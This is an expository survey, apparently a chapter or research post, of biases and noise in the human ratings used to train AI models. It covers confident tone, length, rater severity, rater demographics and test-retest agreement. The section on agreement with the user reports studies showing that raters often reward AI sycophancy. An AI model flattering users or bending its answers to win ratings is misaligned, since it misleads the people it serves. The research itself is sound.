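A confident tone is a more serious problem if it makes raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked what a single quality score leaves out. One group of crowd workers rated AI outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. The researchers then used the errors to predict the scores.

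Six of the ten kinds helped to predict the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting something in the user's request lowered it much less. The other four kinds appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so their effect was hard to measure.

Factual errors lowered ratings only slightly. Raters may have noticed the errors and not cared much, or they may not have noticed them. A false claim takes work to check, unlike a refusal, which is obvious at a glance. Workers also agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind of error.

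A second experiment supports the idea that raters miss errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make AI models sound either authoritative or cautious, had crowd workers mark the errors, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers generally marked too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger in assertive answers. The crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

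The hidden instructions changed the refusal rate as well as the tone. The cautious one raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. The result therefore depends on the researchers' own checks, which account for real differences in accuracy. Those checks are only an estimate of the truth, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias. Raters may reward a confident tone, or good answers may sound more confident.

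A cleaner test would use four versions of an answer about a medicine, two with the right dose and two with the wrong one. In each pair, one version would state the dose without hedging and the other would add "I think". If raters catch the wrong dose less often in the unhedged version, confident wording is making the error harder to notice. If they prefer the unhedged version when the dose is right, that isn't necessarily a bias, because needless hedging makes an answer less useful.

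More recent studies don't show a strong general preference for confident answers. Kirk and colleagues found that committing to clear positions had no measurable effect on ratings once they accounted for length and three other traits. Chen and colleagues found that cautious phrases had almost no effect, though refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by about 2 points out of 100. Neither study tested whether confidence hides mistakes, so they don't contradict the 2023 result or show whether it still holds for newer models, whose errors may be harder to spot whatever the tone.

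### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human preferences reward it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well a response matches the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the human choices:

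P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two responses compare on that feature, and each α is the feature's weight. The largest effects moved the probability by about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to an α of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

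Users are often right, so a response that agrees with them is often correct. The formula includes truthfulness to account for this, but it relies on GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness.

In a separate experiment using 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between a response that convincingly agreed with a user's mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters who can't look anything up. It doesn't show that people enjoy hearing that they are right, because the workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

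Later experiments tested that more directly by having people talk to the AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and trusted it more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, regardless of the order in which they tried the three. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

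After accounting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that more sycophantic responses also received higher ratings. Each extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, compared with 4.88 for each extra point of specificity.

People don't always want more flattery, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with an ordinary AI (4.41 on average) than with either a deliberately objective version (3.76) or the most flattering one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as an AI went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when it became sycophantic. A regression that gives every extra step of agreement the same weight would average the rise and the fall, and might find almost no effect.

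A bias toward agreement in the labels doesn't prove that the labels made a model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

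Researchers still dispute the origin of one form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons its answer when a user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models rarely do this until developers train them to be assistants. But Yang and colleagues found that base models, which haven't had that training, gave up correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time. The two studies measured this differently, and base models are hard to test because they often don't respond like assistants.

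### Style-controlled rankings

Public chatbot rankings have to deal with several of these biases at once. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models, and its ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model of their votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for style:

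P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is the strength of a model. The z terms are the differences between the two responses in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of that feature. For length, the difference is relative to the combined length of both responses:

z = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

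Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are usually twice as long, so z is 0.33. If the weight estimated from the votes for length is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of the lead. That leaves 0.11, so A's predicted win rate is about 53% if both models write answers of the same length.

To estimate the weight, the method relies on answers that are unusually long or short for the models that wrote them. If A and B were the only models, and A's answers were always exactly twice as long as B's, the method could not determine from any number of votes whether A won because of its length or its quality.

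Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

The main objection to this adjustment is that it removes real quality along with the bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The weight on length includes some of that improvement, so every model that writes long answers loses credit for it. If half of A's 0.30 came from useful content, its fair win rate would be about 56%. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the right figure is 53%, 56% or the original 60%.

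Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting model rankings for style makes them better measures of ability. Adjusting for 13 style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48. The comparisons didn't show that the new ranking matched other tests of the models more closely, as it should have if the adjustment mainly removed bias. Those tests may measure different abilities from the ones Compar:IA's users care about, so the adjustment could still be an improvement. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

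A team training a model doesn't have that option because it has to choose one reward. Before it subtracts anything for length, it can run the padding experiment on its own raters. In the example above, the detailed answer led the short one by 0.62, but only 0.20 of that came from length alone. Subtracting 0.20 would remove the bias, while subtracting the full 0.62 would also remove the reward for useful detail.

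## Choosing raters and correcting for how strict they are

The padding experiment measures length bias only in the raters who took part, and other raters might respond differently. If groups of raters differ, a team has to work out whether they disagree about what matters or one group is just stricter, because both can produce the same numbers.

### Values, readings and strictness

Suppose an AI bluntly tells a user that their business plan will fail, and raters judge whether the response is respectful. In one country 73% say yes, and in another 33% do.

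The two groups may understand the question in the same way but have different values, with raters in the second country thinking nobody should speak so bluntly to a stranger. Or they may read the question differently, with raters in the second country taking "respectful" to mean that the response uses polite forms of address. Or raters in the second country may be stricter in general, in which case they would also say yes less often to questions about clarity or accuracy.

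If two groups of raters disagree because their values differ, the team has to decide whose values the model should follow, or train it to adapt to each user. If they interpret the question differently, the team should rewrite it. If one group is only stricter than the other, a statistical correction may be enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes differences in values from differences in interpretation, and warns that consistency checks don't detect the latter, since a rater can apply an unusual interpretation the same way every time.

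A test for differential item functioning helps separate strictness from the other two explanations. An item here is a question that raters answer about each response. It functions differently if people in different groups answer it differently despite having the same underlying view. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applies the test to exam questions. It estimates each item's difficulty separately for each group, puts the estimates on a common scale and compares them. For ratings, an item is difficult if few responses earn a yes on it. The table gives invented difficulties in log odds.

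| Item | First country | Second country | Difference | Left after removing a shared shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clear | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complete | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Respectful | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Strictness explains the shift of 0.5 on every item. For a response of quality 1.0, that shift alone would lower the share of raters who call the response respectful from σ(1.0 − 0.0), or 73%, to σ(1.0 − 0.5), or 62%. The actual share in the second country is σ(1.0 − 1.7), or 33%, so most of the gap between the countries is specific to this item.

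The result depends on the other three items working the same way in both countries. If raters also read "clear" and "complete" differently, the estimate of the shared shift would be wrong. The test also needs many raters in each group, and it can't show whether the remaining 1.2 comes from differences in raters' values or in how they read the item.

To learn whether raters in the two countries disagree because of the question's wording or because of their values, the team has to talk to them. It can ask them to explain the question in their own words and to say what would have changed their answer. If raters in the second country bring up forms of address, the team can ask instead whether the response insults or belittles the user, then repeat the test. If the gap closes, the old wording caused it. If both groups explain the new question in the same way and still disagree, they probably have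 different values.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses separate interview questions for labels that broke the guidelines, cases where the correct label was ambiguous, cases where it depended on personal values, and cases where it seemed to depend on who the rater was.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a rater who sees several reasonable interpretations of a question may consider more than one rating correct. If the form accepts only one, two raters who would both have accepted either rating can appear to disagree. A team could check whether raters actually disagree by letting them mark every rating they consider reasonable.

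### The many-facet Rasch model

Testing researchers have long dealt with strict and lenient graders. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. The quality of the response is θ, the difficulty of the item is δ, and the severity of the rater is α. The threshold τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. θ, δ, α and τ_k are all in log odds, also called logits.

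A yes-or-no item has only one threshold. If it is zero, the formula becomes

P(yes) = σ(θ − δ − α)

This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the response is compared with a threshold of δ + α instead of with another response. The table shows two responses judged on an item of difficulty zero.

| Response | Quality | Severity of its rater | Chance of passing | Chance with a rater of severity 0 |
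|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 73% |
| Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 62% |

X is better, but Y passes more often because a lenient rater graded it. A reward model trained on these raw scores would learn to score Y higher.

Errors from rater severity mostly affect formats that judge one response at a time, such as numerical ratings, checklists and thumbs up or down. If one rater compares X with Y, a severity of 1.0 lowers both scores by the same amount and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the rater is strict only about one kind of response, such as refusals.

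The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. If θ − δ − α is 0.5 for a response on a three-point scale, a rater with thresholds of −1 and 1 gives it a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33%. For a rater with thresholds of −3 and 3, the probabilities are 3%, 90% and 7%. Researchers call this second rater's preference for the middle of the scale "centrality". It hides differences in quality even if the rater is neither strict nor lenient overall.

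Readers have to check which way a scale runs, because if a high score means more harm, a "severe" rater in this formula is the one who reports the least harm. *VetScore* (2026) uses a version of the model to combine ratings of potential harm in answers about animal health, but describes severity as sensitivity to harm.

### Why raters need responses in common

The pass rates of 50% and 73% fit equally well whether X has a quality of 1.0 and its rater a severity of 1.0, or both values are 0. They therefore don't show that X's rater is strict, and more ratings of X by the same rater would not distinguish the two cases.

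The team can separate rater severity from response quality by having both raters judge some of the same other responses. Suppose they both judge many responses of quality 0. The strict rater passes 27% of them and the lenient one 62%. In log odds, those rates are −1.0 and 0.5, so the raters differ in severity by 1.5. In the raw results, Y leads X by 1.0. Adding 1.5 to X's score to correct for its stricter rater puts X ahead by 0.5, which is the true difference.

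The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of severity. With 20 shared responses, the 95% margin of error on the severity estimate of 1.5 is about 1.3. With 100, it is about 0.6, which is still more than X's lead. The raters would need nearly 150 shared responses to bring the margin below 0.5, and the team would also need enough ratings of X and Y.

The model can compare two raters who share no responses if other raters link them. For example, it can compare raters 1 and 3 if both share responses with rater 2. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built a network of such links from 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 crowd workers. Each worker labeled 26 comments on ten items. Six comments came from a common reference set, and the other 20 came in small groups that mixed mild and extreme comments. Several workers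 labeled each group.

This design gave a reliability of 94% for the severity estimates. Kennedy and colleagues then trained a model to predict the labels, with each rater's severity as an extra input so the model could adjust for differences between raters. They note that this doesn't require raters to agree, since two raters who differ in severity should give the same comment different labels. It matters more that each rater reads the items consistently.

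### What happens when researchers correct for severity

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings from an early OpenAI project on training AI to summarize. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of AI model, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

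Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5, which had learned from examples, ranked first among the AI models, and the best model trained with human feedback ranked third. After the correction for strictness, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including the human writers. Rater 10 was among the raters who had scored the top-ranked model severely.

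There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, and differences in strictness should have had little effect on the raw ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate one for all the sources together. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, which is the same problem as with X and Y. The change in ranking could come from raters who were strict only with certain kinds of summary, or it could be an artifact.

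The researchers call their results a proof of concept. New raters could test the corrected ranking by comparing the summaries in pairs, where each rater's overall severity cancels out.

They also suggest flagging raters for retraining if their severity falls below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th. In a large pool, this flags about 5% of raters no matter how good the pool is, so it makes sense for deciding whose work to look at first, but not as grounds for removing anyone.

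Research on sound quality offers somewhat more direct evidence that correction helps. In an experiment with 29,294 speech recordings and 3,363 raters, *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimated each rater's tendencies and corrected for them. This reduced the error of most raters. A model's predictions also matched the corrected test labels more closely, though the researchers would have needed more labels per recording to tell whether the correction had made the labels more accurate. They knew the raters for only 8,190 of the training recordings, so they could correct only those. A team that may want to correct for severity later has to store an anonymous rater ID with every label.

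### AI raters on a human scale

The same measurement model can show how AI raters differ from people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine AI models the ten questions from the hate speech project. They held the comment scores and item difficulties at their values from the human labels and estimated only each AI model's severity and thresholds.

All nine AI models were more inclined to report hatefulness than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to report it, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general measure of ability.

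A single severity figure doesn't describe the difference well, though. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each AI model's severity to vary by item, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The AI models were more likely than their overall severity predicted to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Judging by the largest disagreements, they seemed to take these extreme items more literally than people did. Subtracting a constant from all their ratings wouldn't remove this difference in interpretation.

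Severity also depended on the group a comment targeted. All nine AI models were more likely to report hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to report it in comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the less capable models significantly stricter about what counted as hateful. For one of them, the odds of choosing the next answer up the hatefulness scale fell by almost half.

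A common agreement statistic would have missed some of this. The AI models agreed well with one another on the item about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect). But each step up its five answer options should require a more extreme comment, and in the models' ratings it often didn't.

These results come from one subject, and AI raters don't always differ from people in how strict they are. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of scores for student writing, found that an AI model matched a human expert's overall severity.

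### When strictness is a legitimate view

The main objection to correcting for severity is that a strict rater may be right, or may hold a view that should count. Kennedy and colleagues call the severity parameter a rater's "perspective". Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a deliberately diverse group for *DICES Dataset*, and they argue against treating differences between raters as a bias to remove by default.

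In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to ratings of 100 DICES conversations by five randomly chosen raters. The raters who reported the most and least harm were 2.49 logits apart. On a yes-or-no question, if the more sensitive rater had a 50% chance of flagging a conversation, the other would have an 8% chance. All five applied their own standards with acceptable consistency, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap.

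Niu and colleagues also found that the six safety items, which cover topics such as bias, misinformation and politics, didn't measure a single quality called harm. A rater may be strict about political content and relaxed about misinformation. The standard model gives each rater one severity for all items and assumes that it stays constant over a series of ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls both assumptions potentially unrealistic. Suppose a rater is 1.0 stricter than average about politics and average about everything else. If half the conversations are political, the model will estimate a severity of about 0.5. It will then correct the political ratings too little and add an error of about 0.5 to the others.

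Whether to correct for rater severity depends on the decision the ratings inform. If a team wants to know which of two responses is better, the answer shouldn't depend on which one happened to go to a strict rater. Correcting for severity removes that effect and preserves each rater's ranking of the responses.

When a team wants to know whether a response is safe enough to release, how strict people are is part of what it needs to measure. Suppose 30% of the public would find a joke about their religion unacceptable, and those people are also stricter about other content. A severity correction would give their objections less weight because they object often. It adjusts everyone's ratings to a common standard, usually that of the average rater, which depends on whom the team recruited. A company that hires raters to apply its own policy can reasonably make this correction, but a survey of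 what the public will accept should keep the differences in strictness and use a representative sample.

### Whose preferences the reward learns

Who the raters are can matter as much as any correction. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group 1, which prefers A to B 70% of the time, and 20% belong to group 2, which prefers A 40% of the time. A then wins 64% of the comparisons. If the two groups are equally common among users, their average preference for A is only 55%. Giving the groups equal weight reduces the score gap between A and B from 0.58 to 0.20. At λ = 0.2, the ideal policy then makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, instead of 18 times.

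*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tests this with real preferences. It collected ratings from people around the world and ranked 21 AI models by the ratings of different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, LLaMA-7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

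People also talked about different things. Older participants asked more often about elections and travel, for example. If a model handles election questions badly, older people may rate it lower even if they want the same things from an answer as everyone else. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They also found that people who entered nearly the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?", sometimes preferred different responses.

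The researchers simulated panels that picked one model for everybody, to measure how the choice of raters affects the result. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole liked less than the models picked by panels of 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to pick models that the whole sample liked slightly more than the representative panels' picks, but these models left nonwhite participants worse off, which average satisfaction alone would not show.

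No model was most people's favorite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three others, compared with 25% if all the models were equally popular.

The follow-up with 530 of the participants suggests, however, that the gain from a separate reward for each person may be small. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's ratings together and another that also adapted to each participant's own earlier ratings. People preferred both to an ordinary model, but adapting to the individual added little. Perhaps people's preferences overlap a lot, or perhaps the original ratings, about 46 per person, were too few to learn from.

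Demographic groups sometimes give similar judgments. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each everyday dilemma, and choices were similar across the groups that the researchers recorded. Most participants lived in the US or the UK, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A team can run a pilot with a varied set of raters, then spend more on recruiting for the questions where demographic groups disagree.

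Raters' attitudes can matter even when a question has a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those who disliked AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall than those who liked AI because they missed fewer errors. A pool of raters balanced by age, gender and country could still miss many of an AI's mistakes if its members are enthusiastic about AI.

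### Experts and crowd workers

Experts and ordinary people can disagree in a consistent direction. For part of DICES, 123 people in the US rated all 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues kept the ratings of 104. They compared the majority verdict with a trust and safety expert's verdict, which five other experts had checked. The verdicts differed for 34% of the conversations. The expert alone rated 30% of all conversations "unsafe", and the majority alone rated 4% "unsafe".

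The experts may have been stricter or recognized violations that the crowd missed. They wrote the guidelines for such ratings, so they may also have read the questions differently. Majority voting widens the gap between experts and crowd, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters called unsafe still counts as safe. The expert verdict is the better guide if the labels should reflect company policy, but the 45 unsafe ratings are worth keeping if the labels should show what users find harmful.

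Expert ratings can also agree better with those of AI judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the Rasch model to estimate the quality of 1,600 summaries, first from the ratings of three experts and five crowd workers together and then from the experts' ratings alone. The correlation with estimates from the seven largest AI judges rose from 0.41 to 0.69. This could be because the crowd workers made more random errors or because the experts and the AI judges shared a standard that ordinary readers don't have, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

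Expertise doesn't guarantee reliable labels. Hardy's *All that Glitters* found very low reliability in ratings of classroom teaching, even among experts. A team should therefore have several experts independently label some of the same responses before treating their labels as the correct answers.

### Whether the rater made the judgment

All of this assumes that the recorded label is the rater's own. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies had dismissed contractors who used AI to do their work training OpenAI's models. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

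The contractor who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst said that picking the worst was an attempt to sabotage the models. These accounts from a few anonymous people are evidence that AI use and sabotage happen, but they don't show how often. Even a full count of dismissals would cover only the people who were caught.

A severity correction would not fix such labels, because someone who answers at random isn't strict or lenient, and someone who picks the worst response has reversed the scale. Both are fairly easy to detect with check pairs in which one response is clearly better. Suppose careful raters get 95% of these right, and the team investigates anyone who gets fewer than 16 out of 20. A random clicker has less than a 1% chance of reaching 16, and a careful rater has about a 0.3% chance of scoring below 16. A saboteur who always picks the worse response would get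 none right, unless they recognized the check pairs and answered those honestly.

A contractor who copies a chatbot's answers will probably pass a screening test. Their labels will also look consistent, and if several contractors use the same chatbot, they will agree with one another. The Rasch model would then estimate the chatbot's severity and attribute it to the contractors.

According to Cox, the people who review contractors' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions say not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Clues in the writing can help reviewers check a written critique but not a choice between A and B, which includes no writing.

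A better check might use pairs that people find easy and chatbots get wrong. Cong and colleagues found that features such as a summary's length and wording partly predicted which cases would be easy for people and hard for AI judges. But they studied fairly small models. A team would also have to keep replacing its check pairs as contractors switched to better chatbots.

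## Asking the same question twice

People often change their answers when they see the same pair of responses again, even a few days later. Unless a team measures how often this happens, it can't tell whether two raters who disagree want different things or are both unsure. However, a contractor who copies a chatbot's answers may look more consistent than one who does the work honestly.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Test–retest agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Researchers measure test–retest agreement far less often, as Shvets notes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026).

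### Agreement in early feedback studies

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers hired people to choose the better of two summaries. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. A single agreement rate therefore depends on both the raters' proficiency and the difficulty of the comparisons.

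*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowd workers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Two people may agree that response A is more helpful and response B is safer, yet prefer different responses overall.

| Project | Who agreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | Two raters | 72% |
| OpenAI, summaries from one model | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
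| OpenAI, summaries from one model | Two researchers | 73% |
| OpenAI, early instruction-following models | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| OpenAI, early instruction-following models | Two raters who supplied no training data | 77.3% |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Two crowd workers | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Two crowd workers | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Two crowd workers | 66.5% |

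Recent agreement rates aren't clearly higher than earlier ones. Wu's participants matched the labels in Anthropic's early dataset 56% of the time, and the professionals in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Some of the disagreement in OpenAI's summary project looks like random error. A single rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters matched it 77% of the time. These figures are close to what we would see if raters and researchers all had the same preferences but each independently picked the wrong summary 17% of the time. Any two of them would then agree 72% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong only about 8% of the time, so it would match a researcher 78% of the time.

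The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. These verdicts were no longer independent, since one researcher could have corrected another's oversight or talked them into a mistake.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

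A κ of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If raters choose each side equally often, 68% agreement gives a κ of (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 responses as harmful, but only 5 responses are on both lists. They agree on 90 responses, the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. Two raters who each flagged 10% at random would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time, so κ is only 0.44. Each rater passed half of what the other flagged, which the 90% agreement rate doesn't show.

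Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is often measured as the squared difference between scores. Suppose two raters give four responses the scores (1, 2), (2, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 4). They match exactly only once, but the average squared difference within a response is 0.75, compared with 4.8 between all possible pairs of the eight scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.75/4.8 = 0.84, which is high because the raters clearly agree about which responses are good.

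Shvets used κ to study one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. Most lines of a myth don't begin a new segment, so even careless readings would match on most lines. κ, which corrects for this chance agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the changes.

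Three AI models repeated their labels more consistently than the expert did, with κ between 0.50 and 0.85. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could reveal AI work presented as human. That might help catch contractors who use chatbots, but the human evidence comes from one expert interpreting myths. The models also repeated their work almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months.

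### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. If two raters each have a 90% chance of picking the better response, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and kappa is 0.64. Both figures are the same if each rater instead has a 90% chance of picking the worse response because it is longer.

Raters in the summary project shared a preference of this sort. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that they tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Raters preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% after adjusting for length.

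Hiring raters because they agree with each other can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good and one is longer. Raters who ignore length will agree 50% of the time, while raters who pick the longer answer 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time. A team that keeps the raters with the highest agreement would keep the biased group.

### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a rare test–retest figure for preferences between chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. An AI model wrote both answers but used facts about the participant in only one. Participants rated each pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

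| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people should have been in a good position to judge, since the questions were their own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But the sample is small, so the 95% margin of error on the overall rate is about 11 percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

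A simple model shows what 68% would mean for a choice between two options. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference, but each answer departs from it with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The rater gives the same answer twice if both answers follow the preference or both depart from it:

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

The calculation is the same for two raters with identical preferences, so they would also agree only 68% of the time. Disagreement at that level therefore doesn't show that raters have different values.

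Evidence of different preferences comes from inter-rater agreement that is lower than test–retest agreement. If two raters have opposite preferences about a pair, they agree only when exactly one of them departs from their own preference, which happens 32% of the time in this example. With test–retest agreement r and inter-rater agreement a, the share of pairs on which they have opposite preferences is

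(r − a) / (2r − 1)

| Same rater, asked twice | Two different raters | Pairs with opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | 0% |
| 68% | 62% | 17% |
| 90% | 68% | 28% |

When raters are unstable, a gap of six points between how often they agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other can mean that two people have different preferences on one pair in six. The formula assumes that every answer is equally likely to depart from the rater's preference. It will also overestimate how often preferences differ if raters remember their first answers, because they will seem more stable than they are.

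Test–retest agreement also helps to show how accurate a reward model could be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on strong preferences, where it predicted 72.8% of the choices, and described this as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But 73.9% isn't necessarily the maximum. If each answer has a 15% chance of departing from a fixed preference, a model that knew the preference would predict about 85% of the labels. If people instead have firm preferences about 48% of the pairs and guess on the rest, no model could exceed 74%. Both cases produce about the same retest rate, so the reward model could be close to its maximum accuracy or more than ten points below it.

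### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they searched for cases where one person had rated responses to very similar prompts. They used software to convert each prompt to a list of numbers and kept pairs of prompts whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, which is about one standard deviation of the score changes.

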